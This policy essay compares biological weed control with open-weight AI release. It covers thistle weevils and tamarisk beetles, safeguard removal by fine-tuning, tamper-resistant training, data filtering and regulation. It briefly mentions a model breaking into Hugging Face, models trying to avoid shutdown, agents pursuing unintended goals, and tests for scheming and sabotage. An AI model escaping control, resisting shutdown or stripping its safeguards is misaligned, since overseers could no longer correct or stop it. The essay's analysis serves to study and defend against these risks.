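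The ranchers who welcomed damage to native thistles may have predicted the damage but not counted it as a harm. The release of a cactus moth on the Caribbean island of Nevis in 1957 is a clearer example, because the prickly pears it was meant to destroy were native. Louda, Pemberton and colleagues report that nobody considered the effect on conservation. The moth's diet was the same on the mainland, but more people there had an interest in protecting prickly pears. American officials decided against releasing it there in the 1960s, partly because the plants were a crop in Mexico and fed livestock and wildlife.

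Not valuing a species also makes the other mistakes more likely. If people see no value in native thistles, nobody will pay to find out how many seeds they need, and their decline may go unrecorded. The Platte thistle data exist because ecologists were studying that plant for other reasons.

### Harm that passes through other species

Host tests check whether an agent feeds on the wrong plant, so they can't reveal harm that reaches a species indirectly, through its competitors, predators or food supply. Hinz and colleagues counted only direct attack, but they cite work by Pearson and Callaway and by Carvalheiro and colleagues (2008) as evidence that agents may also cause indirect harm.

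The best-known suspected case involves gall flies released against knapweed, a Eurasian weed of western rangeland. The flies' larvae spend the winter in the knapweed's seed heads, where deer mice eat them. Louda, Pemberton and colleagues describe research in which this extra food appeared to increase the number of mice, which in turn affected the native vegetation. The flies could cause this harm without feeding on native plants, so they could pass every feeding test.

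*Rhinocyllus* also affects other insects. A native fly, *Paracantha culta*, breeds in the same Platte thistle heads, and its numbers fell as the weevil's rose. Louda, Rand and colleagues (2007), in *Indirect effects of an invasive biocontrol weevil on native insect floral herbivores*, report experiments in which the weevil displaced the fly, which suggests that the decline was not a coincidence. Russell and Louda (2005), in *Indirect interaction between two native thistles*, used 12 years of flowering records and four years of insect counts to study how the two native thistles affect each other through the weevil. They found that wavyleaf thistle receives more weevil eggs when Platte thistle has few flower heads, so the decline of one native plant can increase the pressure on another.

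Researchers can look for such connections by recording a whole food web. Henneman and Memmott did this in a remote Hawaiian swamp forest, far from the farmland where people had released parasitic wasps to control caterpillars. They collected 2,112 caterpillars of 58 moth species and reared 216 parasites from them. Of these parasites, 83% belonged to three species introduced for biological control and only 3% were native. About 10% of the caterpillars had parasites, though biocontrol agents parasitized up to 28% of the caterpillars of some native moths. This was mostly direct attack, and nobody knew whether it had reduced the moth populations. But the study also identified native parasites that shared their hosts with the introduced ones, which testing a single pair of species would not have shown.

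Weak agents that remain abundant are the main suspected causes of indirect harm. An agent that nearly eliminates its target weed also destroys most of its own food, so its numbers fall. If it barely harms the weed, both can stay common, and the agent continues to feed mice, compete with native insects or spread to other plants. *Larinus* fits this pattern because it badly damaged Tracy's thistle while doing little harm to Canada thistle.

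There is still little evidence on whether abundant agents do more indirect harm. Hinz and colleagues found that about 14% of releases that became highly abundant led to non-target attack, compared with 12–13% of those that stayed at low or moderate numbers. Abundance therefore seems to make little difference to whether an agent attacks other plants. But their data cover only direct attack and don't measure its severity, so they don't show whether abundant agents do more indirect harm. Regulators still have some reason to treat a weak effect on the weed as a risk as well as a disappointment.

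### Altered image models

The clearest large-scale harm from open-weight models is the synthetic child sexual abuse material that people make with altered image generators. Casper and colleagues call these generators the most common tools for the purpose, citing sources that include the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such images from the internet.

Some developers may never have thought of this danger. Others may have known about it and published anyway, or may have expected their safeguards to prevent it. The resulting images would be the same in each case, so we could identify a particular developer's mistake only from an assessment written before release.

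If developers relied on a separate filter to block illegal images, they misjudged the extent of the harm, because anyone running the model on their own computer can switch the filter off. Removing illegal images from the training data is a stronger measure, and Casper and colleagues describe such filtering as widely accepted practice, but it may not be enough. They treat it as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from filtered data, and an image generator might produce illegal images by combining things it learned separately from lawful ones. Testing for this is difficult because producing such images is a crime in many countries, even for testers.

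A developer could work through the framework that Tse and colleagues wrote for Concordia AI and Z.AI without ever considering abuse imagery. The framework applies only to general-purpose models near the frontier, so a specialised image generator may fall outside it. It discusses deepfakes and unlabelled synthetic images, but none of the red lines it adopts is about abuse imagery. The limited scope is defensible, because covering every small model would burden thousands of harmless projects, but somebody else then has to assess the models it leaves out.

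Tse and colleagues also recommend lighter checks, such as simplified evaluation and self-governance by the community, for models well below the frontier. This makes sense for harms that require great capability, such as designing a weapon, but less sense for harms that depend on how many people use a model. Like the gall flies, an image generator can do a lot of damage by being common, even if it is less capable than the newest models. Developers could therefore set the depth of an assessment by how widely they expect a model to be used, as well as by its capability. They can't know how widely it will be used in advance, but downloads of their earlier models would give a rough estimate.

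### What the framework omits

Tse and colleagues leave both loss of control and systemic risks out of the risks they identify for open-weight release, citing a lack of substantial evidence that open release makes either worse. Systemic risks are harms that arise from AI's effects on society as a whole rather than from a single misuse or accident.

There is a good case for leaving some harms out of the framework, since one that included every imaginable harm would be of little use to a developer. The framework is about what publishing the weights changes, and a closed model can also escape its developer's control. The experimental model that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 was closed. Open weights may reduce this danger, because outside researchers can examine a model's internal workings for signs of misalignment. Openness can also weaken a few large companies' hold on the market, and many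 people would count that hold as a systemic risk.

The thistle case shows, though, that a lack of evidence of harm can mean little. Zwölfer and Harris may well have been right when they wrote in 1984 that the effects on native thistles in Canada had been negligible. But the weevil reached the Platte thistle sites in 1993, and the damage there could be measured only because ecologists had been recording those plants since the 1970s.

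Evidence about open-weight models will be harder to collect. If a closed model tries to avoid being shut down, its developer may find the attempt in the logs, but perhaps nobody will report it when a downloaded copy does the same on a private machine. Tse and colleagues describe monitoring after release as underdeveloped. The records might show more incidents with closed models even if openness made loss of control more likely.

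The comparison is limited because the evidence against *Rhinocyllus* was specific. People had seen it feeding on *Cirsium* in Europe, but nobody has comparable field evidence that publishing model weights makes loss of control more likely. A general worry should count for less than a record of the plants an insect eats.

Openness could plausibly worsen the risk from a misaligned model, and the framework covers part of how this could happen. Tse and colleagues count a model's own misalignment among the possible sources of harm, and say that open weights add to these sources and that fine-tuning by the community can introduce unpredictable behaviour. If someone turned a model into an AI agent and it started pursuing a goal its user never intended, the host of a closed model could cut it off, but the developer of an open one could not. Publishing the weights might not change the chance of such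 an event but still make it harder to stop, so a claim of "no evidence that openness worsens the risk" needs to cover recovery as well as likelihood.

The omission also leaves a gap within the framework, because its red lines include loss of control but its list of risks does not explain how publication might bring a model closer to that line. Developers could fill some of this gap with existing tests. Evaluators could fine-tune versions of a model to act more independently, then check them for scheming and sabotage, using tests like those Apollo Research ran on Inkling. If the results matched those for the original model, they would support the framework's position, which now rests on a lack of research.

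Systemic risks are harder to test for before release, and the framework already includes some under another name. Tse and colleagues warn that when many products depend on a few open models, one flaw can cause failures in all those products at once, but they class this as an accident. They also say that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, even if each release looks acceptable on its own. Assessing one model at a time will tend to miss this cumulative risk. The people affected may not have built or downloaded any of the models, so developers would have to ask outsiders which harms to assess.

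## Spread and change after release

A release can affect people in countries that never approved it. In 1957, the cactus moth *Cactoblastis cactorum* was released on Caribbean islands to control native prickly pears regarded as weeds. The moth later reached Florida, although American officials had decided against releasing it on the mainland. According to Hinz and colleagues, it may have spread there on its own or travelled on nursery plants from the Dominican Republic. It now threatens Florida's native prickly pears, including the critically endangered *Opuntia spinosissima*.

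The moth ate prickly pears in Florida just as it had in the Caribbean, so even a perfect feeding test in 1957 would have helped only if somebody had also asked where the moth might spread. Hinz and colleagues think people should have anticipated its arrival in the United States, which seems fair given the short distance and the trade in live plants. But the countries that released the moth did so lawfully, and Florida had no say in their decisions.

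Of the 457 agents that practitioners had released by 2008, 67 spread to other countries, and 14 of these (21%) attacked non-target plants there. Eight of the 14 had also done so in the country where they were first released. The other six had no recorded attacks in that country, so monitoring there would probably have given no warning. Hinz and colleagues mention another 19 agents that arrived by accident and that practitioners then spread on purpose. Three of these attacked non-target plants.

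A test list drawn up for one country can omit the plants most at risk in the next, which is one likely reason biocontrol organisms cause trouble abroad. Testers can add the weed's relatives from neighbouring countries, but a model developer can't plan for one country at a time, because people almost everywhere can download a model on the same day. A developer that tests for harmful answers only in English and Chinese is in much the same position as a tester who has tried only one island's plants.

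### A limit set by day length

Tamarisk, also called saltcedar, is a shrub from Eurasia and North Africa that has taken over riverbanks in the western United States and northern Mexico. *Hybridization and range expansion in tamarisk beetles (Diorhabda spp.)* puts the invaded area at 360,000 hectares or more. US government researchers began studying biological control of the shrub in 1986. The first agent, released in 2001, was the northern tamarisk beetle, *Diorhabda carinulata*, from China and Kazakhstan.

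The beetle did well at northern sites but failed to establish south of the 38th parallel, which crosses southern Utah and southern Colorado. *Seasonal Timing of Diapause Induction Limits the Effective Range of Diorhabda elongata* (Bean, Dudley and Keller, 2007), which uses an older name for the beetle, traced the failure to the timing of its winter dormancy. The adults stop reproducing and go dormant when the days become shorter than a threshold, which the researchers measured at between 14 hours 50 minutes and 15 hours 8 minutes, depending on temperature. Midsummer days are shorter farther south, so beetles there went dormant while it was still summer and used up their fat reserves before the winter was over.

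Bean and colleagues predicted that early dormancy would kill more beetles south of the 38th parallel and leave the survivors poorly synchronized with the tamarisk. They saw this as a drawback and a reason to try beetles from other populations in the south. People who wanted to keep the beetle out of Arizona and New Mexico, which lie entirely south of that line, could see it as a protection.

The limit did not last. *Evolution of critical day length for diapause induction enables range expansion* (Bean, Dalin and Dudley, 2012) reports that the day-length threshold had fallen in beetles sampled from four sites seven years after the introduction. At one site, the lower threshold was associated with 16 more days of reproduction a year. By 2017 or 2018 the beetle had reached Blythe, California, about 450 km south of the 38th parallel.

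Clark, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation at the edge*, checked whether the difference was inherited. They collected beetles from four of the original release sites and four sites on the southern front. They bred the beetles in the laboratory and tested second-generation females, to even out differences in how the beetles had grown up. They exposed each female to one of two day lengths, the longer close to the threshold of the beetles at Delta, Utah, and the shorter close to that of the beetles at Topock Marsh, Arizona.

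| Origin of the beetles | Dormant with 14 h 20 min of light | Dormant with 12 h 40 min of light |
|---|---|---|
| Original northern sites | 64% | 99% |
| Southern front | 11% | 84% |

The southern sites differed in ways the averages don't show. At the two sites where frost comes latest, fewer than half of the beetles went dormant even with the shorter days, while at the two cooler sites nearly all of them did. The beetles seem to have adapted to local winters rather than to the south in general.

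Clark and colleagues also suggest why gradual spread worked after direct releases had failed. Under day lengths like those at home, females from Delta varied in how soon they went dormant, and much of this variation was heritable. Under southern day lengths, the researchers detected no heritable variation. Natural selection would therefore have had little variation to act on in beetles moved straight to the south, but more in beetles that moved a little farther each year. The failed southern releases were a poor test of whether the beetles could ever live there, because they tested only whether the beetles could do so immediately.

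### A bird that nests in the weed

The southwestern willow flycatcher, an endangered songbird, nests in tamarisk as well as in native trees. The Wildlife Management Institute's *Saltcedar, Flycatcher and Saltcedar Leaf Beetle* explains that in parts of the Southwest, tamarisk has crowded out the native willows and cottonwoods and is now the only suitable place to nest. A beetle released to strip tamarisk can therefore harm the bird even if it works as intended. A survey of the animals living in the tamarisk could have revealed this risk, which feeding tests could not detect.

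The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), which issues permits for biocontrol releases, began its own programme to release tamarisk leaf beetles in 13 states in 2005. It left out New Mexico, Arizona and California because it knew the beetles might destroy the southwestern willow flycatcher's nesting habitat there, according to Coyote Gulch's *Southwestern willow flycatcher boots tamarisk leaf beetles from 13 states* (2010), a repost of a news story by Mead Gruver. Only two of the 13 states lay within the bird's historical breeding range, and APHIS chose release sites outside the bird's habitat.

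According to APHIS's *Availability of an Environmental Assessment and Finding of No Significant Impact* (2019), the beetles spread farther than the agency had anticipated, and people also deliberately carried them into flycatcher habitat. In that habitat, the beetles defoliated the tamarisk and made it harder for the birds to nest. So evolution was only one of several causes, and APHIS doesn't separate their effects.

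The Center for Biological Diversity's *Agriculture Department Forced to Re-examine Tamarisk Leaf-eating Beetle Program* (2009) announced that a lawsuit by campaigners had made the government re-evaluate the programme. A year later, Dowdy's *USDA APHIS PPQ Moratorium for Biological Control of Saltcedar* (2010) told state officials that APHIS had ended the programme and cancelled all permits for releasing the beetles or moving them between states. It warned of penalties of up to $250,000 for each unauthorised movement. APHIS's *Moving Tamarisk Leaf Beetles* urges landowners not to bring the beetles onto their property.

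The Center sued again in 2013. In 2016 the court upheld one of the Center's five claims, finding that APHIS had failed its duty to use its powers to conserve endangered species. In 2018 the court ordered the agency to propose conservation measures for the bird. APHIS finished assessing them in 2019, when the beetles had already been colonising new southern sites for years.

### Diets have changed less than calendars

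If a beetle can evolve new seasonal timing within a few years, regulators might reasonably worry that it could also evolve to feed on new plants. van Klinken and Edwards (2002) reviewed the evidence in *Is host-specificity of weed biological control agents likely to evolve rapidly*, by which time practitioners had released more than 352 agents. They distinguished between an agent getting better at using plants already within its fundamental host range and an agent becoming able to live on a plant it could not use before.

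They found no case of an agent whose fundamental host range had widened. Many supposed "host shifts" involved no known genetic change. One example is the gall wasp that South Africa released against an Australian wattle. The researchers who reported the wasp on two other plants had explained this ecologically, for instance by crowding on the wattle, but later papers cited it as an example of rapid evolution.

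The only possible case of an agent getting better at using an existing host was a leaf beetle that California released in 1946 against St John's wort. In 1975, people noticed it on a related ornamental, *Hypericum calycinum*. In a laboratory test, larvae from populations on the ornamental survived better on it than larvae from populations on the weed. But the test used only 30 larvae, and the beetles may simply have been encountering the ornamental more often, because people had been planting more of it along roads. Van Klinken and Edwards wanted the test repeated more rigorously.

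They argue that host ranges stayed stable because selection can only improve an ability that already exists to some degree. If no larva survives on a plant, none leaves offspring that might do slightly better. An insect may also need several separate changes before it can live on a new plant, for example in where it lays eggs, what the adults eat and how the larvae develop. The one exception they allow is an insect kept off a plant by a single repellent chemical, since any of several mutations might remove that barrier, though they knew of no example.

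An insect's preferences among plants it can already use may change much faster. In one wild population of an American checkerspot butterfly, the share of females that preferred an introduced weed to their native host rose from under 10% to over 50% in eight years. The butterfly is not a biocontrol agent, but van Klinken and Edwards treat cases like it as a reason to require practitioners to give reasons why an agent's use of a non-target plant won't increase.

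The evidence on diet is mostly a lack of counterexamples, and van Klinken and Edwards acknowledge that nobody had kept systematic records of non-target attack. Later work fits their conclusion. The thistle weevil *Rhinocyllus* still preferred musk thistle after 28 generations in North America, and Hinz and colleagues did not need evolution to explain any of the four false negatives they found. But Szűcs, Schaffner and colleagues (2012) wrote in *Post-introduction evolution in the biological control agent Longitarsus jacobaeae* that researchers had rarely assessed rapid evolution in biological control. Their own study, of a ragwort beetle moved from lowland Italy to a mountain in Oregon, was also about climate.

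A regulator can put more trust in a finding that an agent cannot develop on a plant than in a finding that it avoids the plant or that the climate will keep it away.

### Models change because people change them

The tamarisk beetle reached Blythe about sixteen years after its first release. Someone with suitable hardware can fine-tune a small model in an afternoon and share the result the same evening. Others can then modify that version further.

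Casper and colleagues write of "thousands" of text models fine-tuned to disable safeguards, and add that sites such as Hugging Face can struggle to find and remove models that break their rules. Their figure is an order of magnitude, and no count could include the versions that people keep to themselves. Testing every derivative would be expensive, particularly if the testers also had to try fine-tuning each one.

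The safeguards inside a model usually come from a late stage of training that teaches it to refuse certain requests, so users can't just switch them off as they can a separate filter. But further training can remove them. *TamperBench* (2026), a system for testing models under many kinds of modification, cites studies in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples suppressed the refusals, and others in which harmless fine-tuning weakened them. A hospital that trains a model on its own records might therefore make it less safe without meaning to. According to *TamperBench*, evaluators often test only the original model, which makes its safeguards look sturdier than they are.

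Late training is easy to undo because it tends to leave the underlying knowledge in place. Similarly, an insect's preference can change while its ability stays the same. With an open-weight model, however, somebody can choose how the behavior changes.

### Training a model to resist retraining

Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. One approach, tamper-resistant training, simulates attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the attacks fail. Tamirisa and colleagues published a version called TAR in 2024.

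Later that year, Qi and colleagues questioned how researchers had measured the durability of TAR and another defence, RepNoise. According to *A Few Steps Further* (2026), they found that repeating an attack with different random seeds (the arbitrary numbers that fix chance details of a training run) could overturn the original conclusions, as could changing the training software, the prompt format or the data. If a defence fails with a new seed, its first result was probably due partly to luck. The two trials that cleared the broom beetle on tagasaste were weak evidence for much the same reason.

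TAR may also damage the model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) left TAR out of its comparison because the method was resource-intensive and delicate. The paper cites two earlier evaluations in which TAR performed poorly against fine-tuning and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

According to Casper and colleagues, the inventors of such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, whereas other researchers have found that even the best methods withstand only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. A step is one adjustment of the weights, usually after the model has processed a batch of examples, so 500 steps with 16 examples per batch would use 8,000 examples. Some of the apparent gap may therefore come from the different units. The reversals that Qi and colleagues found are better evidence that the early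 claims were too strong.

*A Few Steps Further* (2026) also reports that defences erode as fine-tuning continues. It extends the tests from two defences to six, drawn from a taxonomy of fifteen. It compares testing with too little fine-tuning to a familiar mistake in computer security, in which researchers try a weak attack and conclude that the defence is strong. The attacker alone decides how long to train, so a defence that holds for 500 steps offers little protection if it fails at 1,000.

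### Leaving the knowledge out

*Deep Ignorance* tries to prevent a model from learning dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on the same amount of text. They trained one on unfiltered data and others on data from which they had removed documents related to biological threats.

The filter had two stages. A simple program first passed any document with fewer than two matches to a list of suspicious terms, which cleared about 92% of the documents in the main training set. A small language model could then check whether each remaining document was actually about the hazardous topics. This second stage used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the main model. The strictest version skipped it and removed every document the word list had flagged, including some harmless biology.

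The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 24,453 scientific documents about the filtered subjects. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). Earlier defences, which were added after the main training run, had lasted less than a tenth as long. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests of knowledge and reasoning.

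O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned some models on harmless Wikipedia text. This quickly undid "circuit breaking", a defence that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of hazardous material. It did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats, because they had never learned that material and so the training had nothing to uncover.

Filtering is weakest when somebody supplies the missing information. The team had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the relevant summary before answering. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by the same open-book test.

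How much this matters is debatable. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the information, a person could also find it without the model. Casper and colleagues reply in effect that finding information takes skill. Human experts search their subject better than novices, and a model trained on biology may likewise search it better than one that was not. They knew of no direct test of this in large models. If they are right, filtering would still make a model less useful to an attacker who gives it internet access.

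O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering suits precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small share of its training documents. Filtering has worked poorly against general tendencies such as toxic language, and in two studies it left models more vulnerable to some kinds of prompt. Hacking is difficult to filter for because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues report that filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss, and that developers often publish too little about their filters for anyone to compare them.

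The experiment was small by current standards. The models were far weaker than leading ones, and the tests mostly measured factual knowledge rather than the ability to help with a practical task. O'Brien and colleagues say that better attacks would probably have extracted more.

### What it costs to remove a limit

A model trained on filtered data resembles an insect that cannot develop on a plant, while a model that only refuses requests resembles an insect that prefers other plants. In both fields, inability is the more durable limit. But an insect has to inherit the traits it needs to live on a new plant, and natural selection is not directed toward producing them. Someone who wants a filtered model to know about pathogens can deliberately train it on documents about them, if they can afford to collect the documents and run the training.

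One of O'Brien and colleagues' attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour. Good training data may cost much more. O'Brien and colleagues note that the collection they used, along with related datasets and tests, cost more than $200,000 to create. They think that collecting suitable material could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. They regard data as the likely bottleneck, but Casper and colleagues are less sure that it is a meaningful one.

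Tse and colleagues point to another barrier. Fine-tuning and running the largest models takes a lot of computing power and skill, so at the frontier the risk comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. This protection is real, but it is weaker than it looks if one of them shares the altered weights. Suppose 200 groups could strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, and each has a 1% chance of doing so in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that at least one does is

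1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

A useful new trait in a beetle can also spread after arising once, but it spreads by breeding.

The cost of removing a safeguard tends to fall over time, as computing gets cheaper and more people learn the techniques. A safeguard that costs $50,000 to remove might be adequate at release but inadequate five years later. It can still be worth having, because it deters casual attackers and gives defenders time to prepare.

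Developers could therefore report a safeguard's strength as the effort needed to break it, along with the date of the test, just as they can for the result of an adversarial fine-tuning test. Ideally, testers would continue until the safeguard failed. If they stop before then, as O'Brien and colleagues did after about 10,000 steps, they have found only a lower bound on that effort. They should also repeat the tests after ordinary fine-tuning and with relevant documents supplied, because many users will do both without intending to attack the model.

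## Who approves a release, and what escapes approval

In the United States, releasing a new foreign insect to control a weed requires a federal permit, which can take decades to get, but no American law requires a permit to publish a model's weights.

### A weevil's route to approval

Garlic mustard is a European plant that has spread to at least 37 US states, where it crowds out native plants on the forest floor. Researchers at the Swiss centre of CABI, an international research organisation, began looking for insects to control it in April 1998 (Hinz 2008, *Prospects for the classical biological control of the environmental weed Alliaria petiolata*). One of their four main candidates was *Ceutorhynchus scrobicollis*, a weevil up to 4 mm long whose larvae tunnel through the plant's leaf stalks and root crown.

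An American application normally starts with the list of plants to test. According to APHIS's *Technical Advisory Group for Biological Control Agents of Weeds Manual* (2025), researchers should send this list to the Technical Advisory Group (TAG), a panel whose members mostly represent federal agencies. The panel can suggest more plants before researchers spend years testing the wrong ones. Canadian and Mexican officials also take part.

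The weevil's test list had 116 species and subspecies, 85 of them in the mustard family. CABI ran most of the tests in Switzerland, and the University of Minnesota ran others in quarantine. Minnesota's environmental trust fund helped pay, according to LCCMR's *M.L. 2013 Project Abstract*, a report to the state commission that recommends the fund's spending. Native plant societies and state nature-preserve commissions also contributed.

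The test results needed interpretation, and the people proposing the release provided it. APHIS's *Environmental release of Ceutorhynchus scrobicollis* (2025) reports that females with no alternative laid eggs on nearly half of the mustard-family plants. Most of those plants did not support larvae, though, and the weevil completed its development on only five of the 50 plants tested for larval growth. One of the five was savoy cabbage, from which a single adult emerged. The researchers sensibly dismissed this as a laboratory artefact, because the weevil ignored cabbage in choice tests and nobody in Europe had reported it as a cabbage pest.

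The Technical Advisory Group for Biological Control Agents of Weeds (TAG) received the petition in September 2011. Each member recommends release, release with reservations, or no release, and the chair weighs their reasons instead of counting votes. If eight reviewers favour release and four oppose it, the chair may still recommend against it. If an agency misses the deadline without asking for more time, the chair treats it as not opposing the petition, so a lack of objections may just mean that few people read it.

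TAG only advises, and APHIS can disagree with it. *Successes We May Not Have Had* (Hinz, Schwarzländer and colleagues, 2014) describes another weevil that TAG recommended but APHIS rejected because it might harm safflower.

APHIS also has to consult the Fish and Wildlife Service about endangered species. It sent its first assessment of the garlic mustard weevil in May 2019 and revised it twice before the service agreed in September 2023. One of the harder cases was *Streptanthus niger*, an endangered plant that grows only on a peninsula near San Francisco. One adult weevil had emerged from one of these plants, and none from 21 others. The researchers argued that the weevil was unlikely to reach the peninsula, because garlic mustard does not grow in California, and could not last there, because *S. niger* offers little food in late summer.

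In 2024 APHIS asked 170 tribes in 23 states for comments. It published its environmental assessment in July 2025 and announced a finding of no significant impact on 5 February 2026. APHIS said only that it would begin reviewing permit applications, each of which requires consultation with the affected states. By then, almost 28 years had passed since the project began, and more than 14 since the petition. Researchers spent some of that time on further studies, including tests of *Streptanthus niger* in the metal-rich soil where it grows naturally.

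Several bodies could have blocked the weevil's release. APHIS must refuse a permit if it has reason to believe that an agent endangers American agriculture or a listed species. Opposition from the Fish and Wildlife Service or from tribes usually ends a review, and a state can withhold its approval of a permit for release within its borders.

The process is still changing. According to the Federal Register (2026), the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, issued a rule in February 2025 rescinding its regulations on environmental review. APHIS now follows the Department of Agriculture's regulations. It also now posts petitions for 30 days of public comment after an advisory group recommends them (APHIS, *Stakeholder Consultation for Proposed Environmental Release of Novel Biological Control Agents*).

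### Other countries' rules

New Zealand's Hazardous Substances and New Organisms Act 1996 sets minimum standards that no benefit can outweigh. The Environmental Protection Authority must decline an organism that is likely to significantly displace a native species within its natural habitat, significantly degrade natural habitats, or significantly harm human health or the country's genetic diversity. An organism that meets these standards must still be expected to do more good than harm. The authority invites public submissions on an application for release, and it holds a hearing if a submitter asks to speak. Regional councils and the Department of Conservation pay for much of the weed research, and Landcare Research does much of the testing.

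The New Zealand standard protects every native species, whereas the strongest American protection, the Endangered Species Act, covers only species on the federal list. Platte thistle, the Nebraska plant that a seed-feeding weevil has pushed towards extinction, is not on that list. American officials would have to consider harm to it in their environmental review, but the Act would not require them to refuse the agent.

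Australia's Biological Control Act 1984 grew out of a dispute over whether a European plant was a weed. Graziers in much of the country called it Paterson's curse and wanted to get rid of it. Beekeepers valued its nectar, and some South Australian graziers, who called it Salvation Jane, relied on it as fodder in dry years. In 1980 opponents won a court injunction against releasing insects to control it. The Act created a procedure for settling such conflicts, with public notice and, where needed, an inquiry. Once the authorities have declared a target and an agent under the Act, opponents can no longer sue to block the release or claim damages for its effects. An inquiry found that controlling the plant would do more good than harm, and releases went ahead later in the decade. Australian officials now handle most agents under ordinary biosecurity and environmental law.

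The international standard, ISPM 3, leaves the decision to approve a release to the importing country. It recommends that the national plant protection authority analyse the risks, including those to non-target organisms, before a release. It also encourages the authority to tell neighbouring countries about a planned first release that may affect them, but gives them no veto. The regional standard from NAPPO, the North American Plant Protection Organization, likewise has applicants petition the authority in the country of release.

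### Organisms that escaped review

These procedures work best for a new plant-eating insect that someone openly proposes to import. Predators and parasitoids (insects whose young develop in or on another insect and kill it) long faced much lighter testing. Van Driesche and Hoddle (1997), in *Should arthropod parasitoids and predators be subject to host range testing*, found that projects had usually checked only whether the candidate attacked the pest, whether it would attack the pest's other parasitoids, and whether it threatened useful insects, such as those released to control weeds. Native insects such as moths therefore got less protection than the insects released against weeds did.

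There were practical reasons for this. Live insect colonies take more work to maintain than potted plants, so each test costs more. Relatedness is also a weaker guide to what a parasitoid will attack. Some parasitoid wasps of leaf-mining moths choose hosts largely by habitat and will attack up to 40 species from several families if the larvae are feeding on the undersides of the right leaves. Van Driesche and Hoddle recommended modestly more testing on continents and considerably more on islands, but urged caution about making it compulsory.

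The legal basis for American regulation probably contributed too, because APHIS's authority over a biocontrol agent depends on the agent's risk to plants. An insect that eats weeds is a possible plant pest, while a wasp that kills caterpillars mainly endangers other insects. The introduced wasps in the Hawaiian swamp forest show how much such a rule can miss. Some of these agents now get public review. In autumn 2026, APHIS invited comments on a wasp proposed for use against the cactus moth, which was once a biocontrol agent itself.

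Nineteen weed agents arrived by accident, and no one reviewed them before people began spreading them on purpose. Hinz and colleagues report that three of them attacked non-target plants: an aquatic moth, a mealybug and the organism that causes rose rosette disease. That is 16%, close to the 13% for deliberately introduced agents, but 19 cases are too few to show whether skipping review made attacks more likely. According to the world catalogue of weed agents, some of the later redistribution may have been illegal or unapproved.

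Leaked weights raise the same problem. In early 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but someone posted the weights online within about two weeks, and other people copied and built on them. A rule that applies only when a developer chooses to publish would not cover a leak. To do that, it would also have to apply to whoever redistributes the weights, and it would work much better if it required developers to protect them from theft.

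### Who can stop an open-weight release

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a legal duty to test. It sets extra duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission, carry out evaluations that include adversarial testing, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

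Open models below that level are exempt from some documentation duties if the licence is free and the weights and basic technical information are public. Their developers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Open models with systemic risk do not get the exemption.

None of this requires approval before release, so a developer can assess its own model and publish the weights. The Commission, whose enforcement powers over these models began in August 2026, can impose fines and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For open weights, such an order could close the official download page but could not remove copies already made.

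The Commission's guidelines also leave most altered copies outside these duties. Someone who modifies a model normally becomes responsible as a new developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ calculations, that threshold is about 3 × 10²⁴. The two-chip, 17-hour fine-tuning attack on a small model described earlier would have used about 10²⁰, assuming 10¹⁵ calculations per second on each chip, so even an attack a thousand times larger would be far below the threshold.

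American weed regulators are stricter about variants. In June 2026 APHIS (2026) announced that it had completed a supplemental environmental assessment for a sap-sucking insect to control knotweeds. The assessment was needed because the new insects came from Murakami in Japan. This is a sensible precaution after the trouble with Portuguese gorse pod moths in New Zealand. Nobody could review every fine-tuned model this way, so the assessment of the original model has to allow for how people will modify it later.

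The computing threshold can also miss the image generators that people alter to produce abuse material. It is a reasonable proxy for general ability, but these models can fall well below it. As with the wasps, the measure that triggers the law fits one kind of harm better than another.

No US federal law in force by early December 2026 required approval to release open weights. California requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, but does not license their models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) reported that three major proposals before Congress would all let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would come closest to a permit system by requiring approval before an advanced model is released. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act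 would create a regulator without setting binding federal safety standards.

China has the most direct power over the leading open models, because its companies publish most of them. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models* that Beijing can stop a Chinese company from releasing weights, by legal or other means, and so must have considered the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for openness and open source, but also for security and controllability. Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance these goals.

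He doubts that fear of political dissent will lead to a ban, since the authorities already watch the platforms where dissidents would have to organise. He thinks cyber threats to Chinese interests are more likely to lead to one. Shen (2026) quotes another researcher, Mark Witzke, who expects that China may come to see open models as too dangerous once their cyber and biological risks approach those of the strongest closed models.

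China's published rules cover release in less detail. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that the 2023 measures on generative AI mainly concern content, intellectual property and users' rights. The AI Safety Governance Framework, now at version 3.0, is guidance rather than a licensing law. Tse and colleagues report that TC260, the standards committee behind the framework, recommends that developers and open-source communities work together to disclose risks and define prohibited uses. A company in China may therefore need the government's tolerance to release a model but have no published test to pass.

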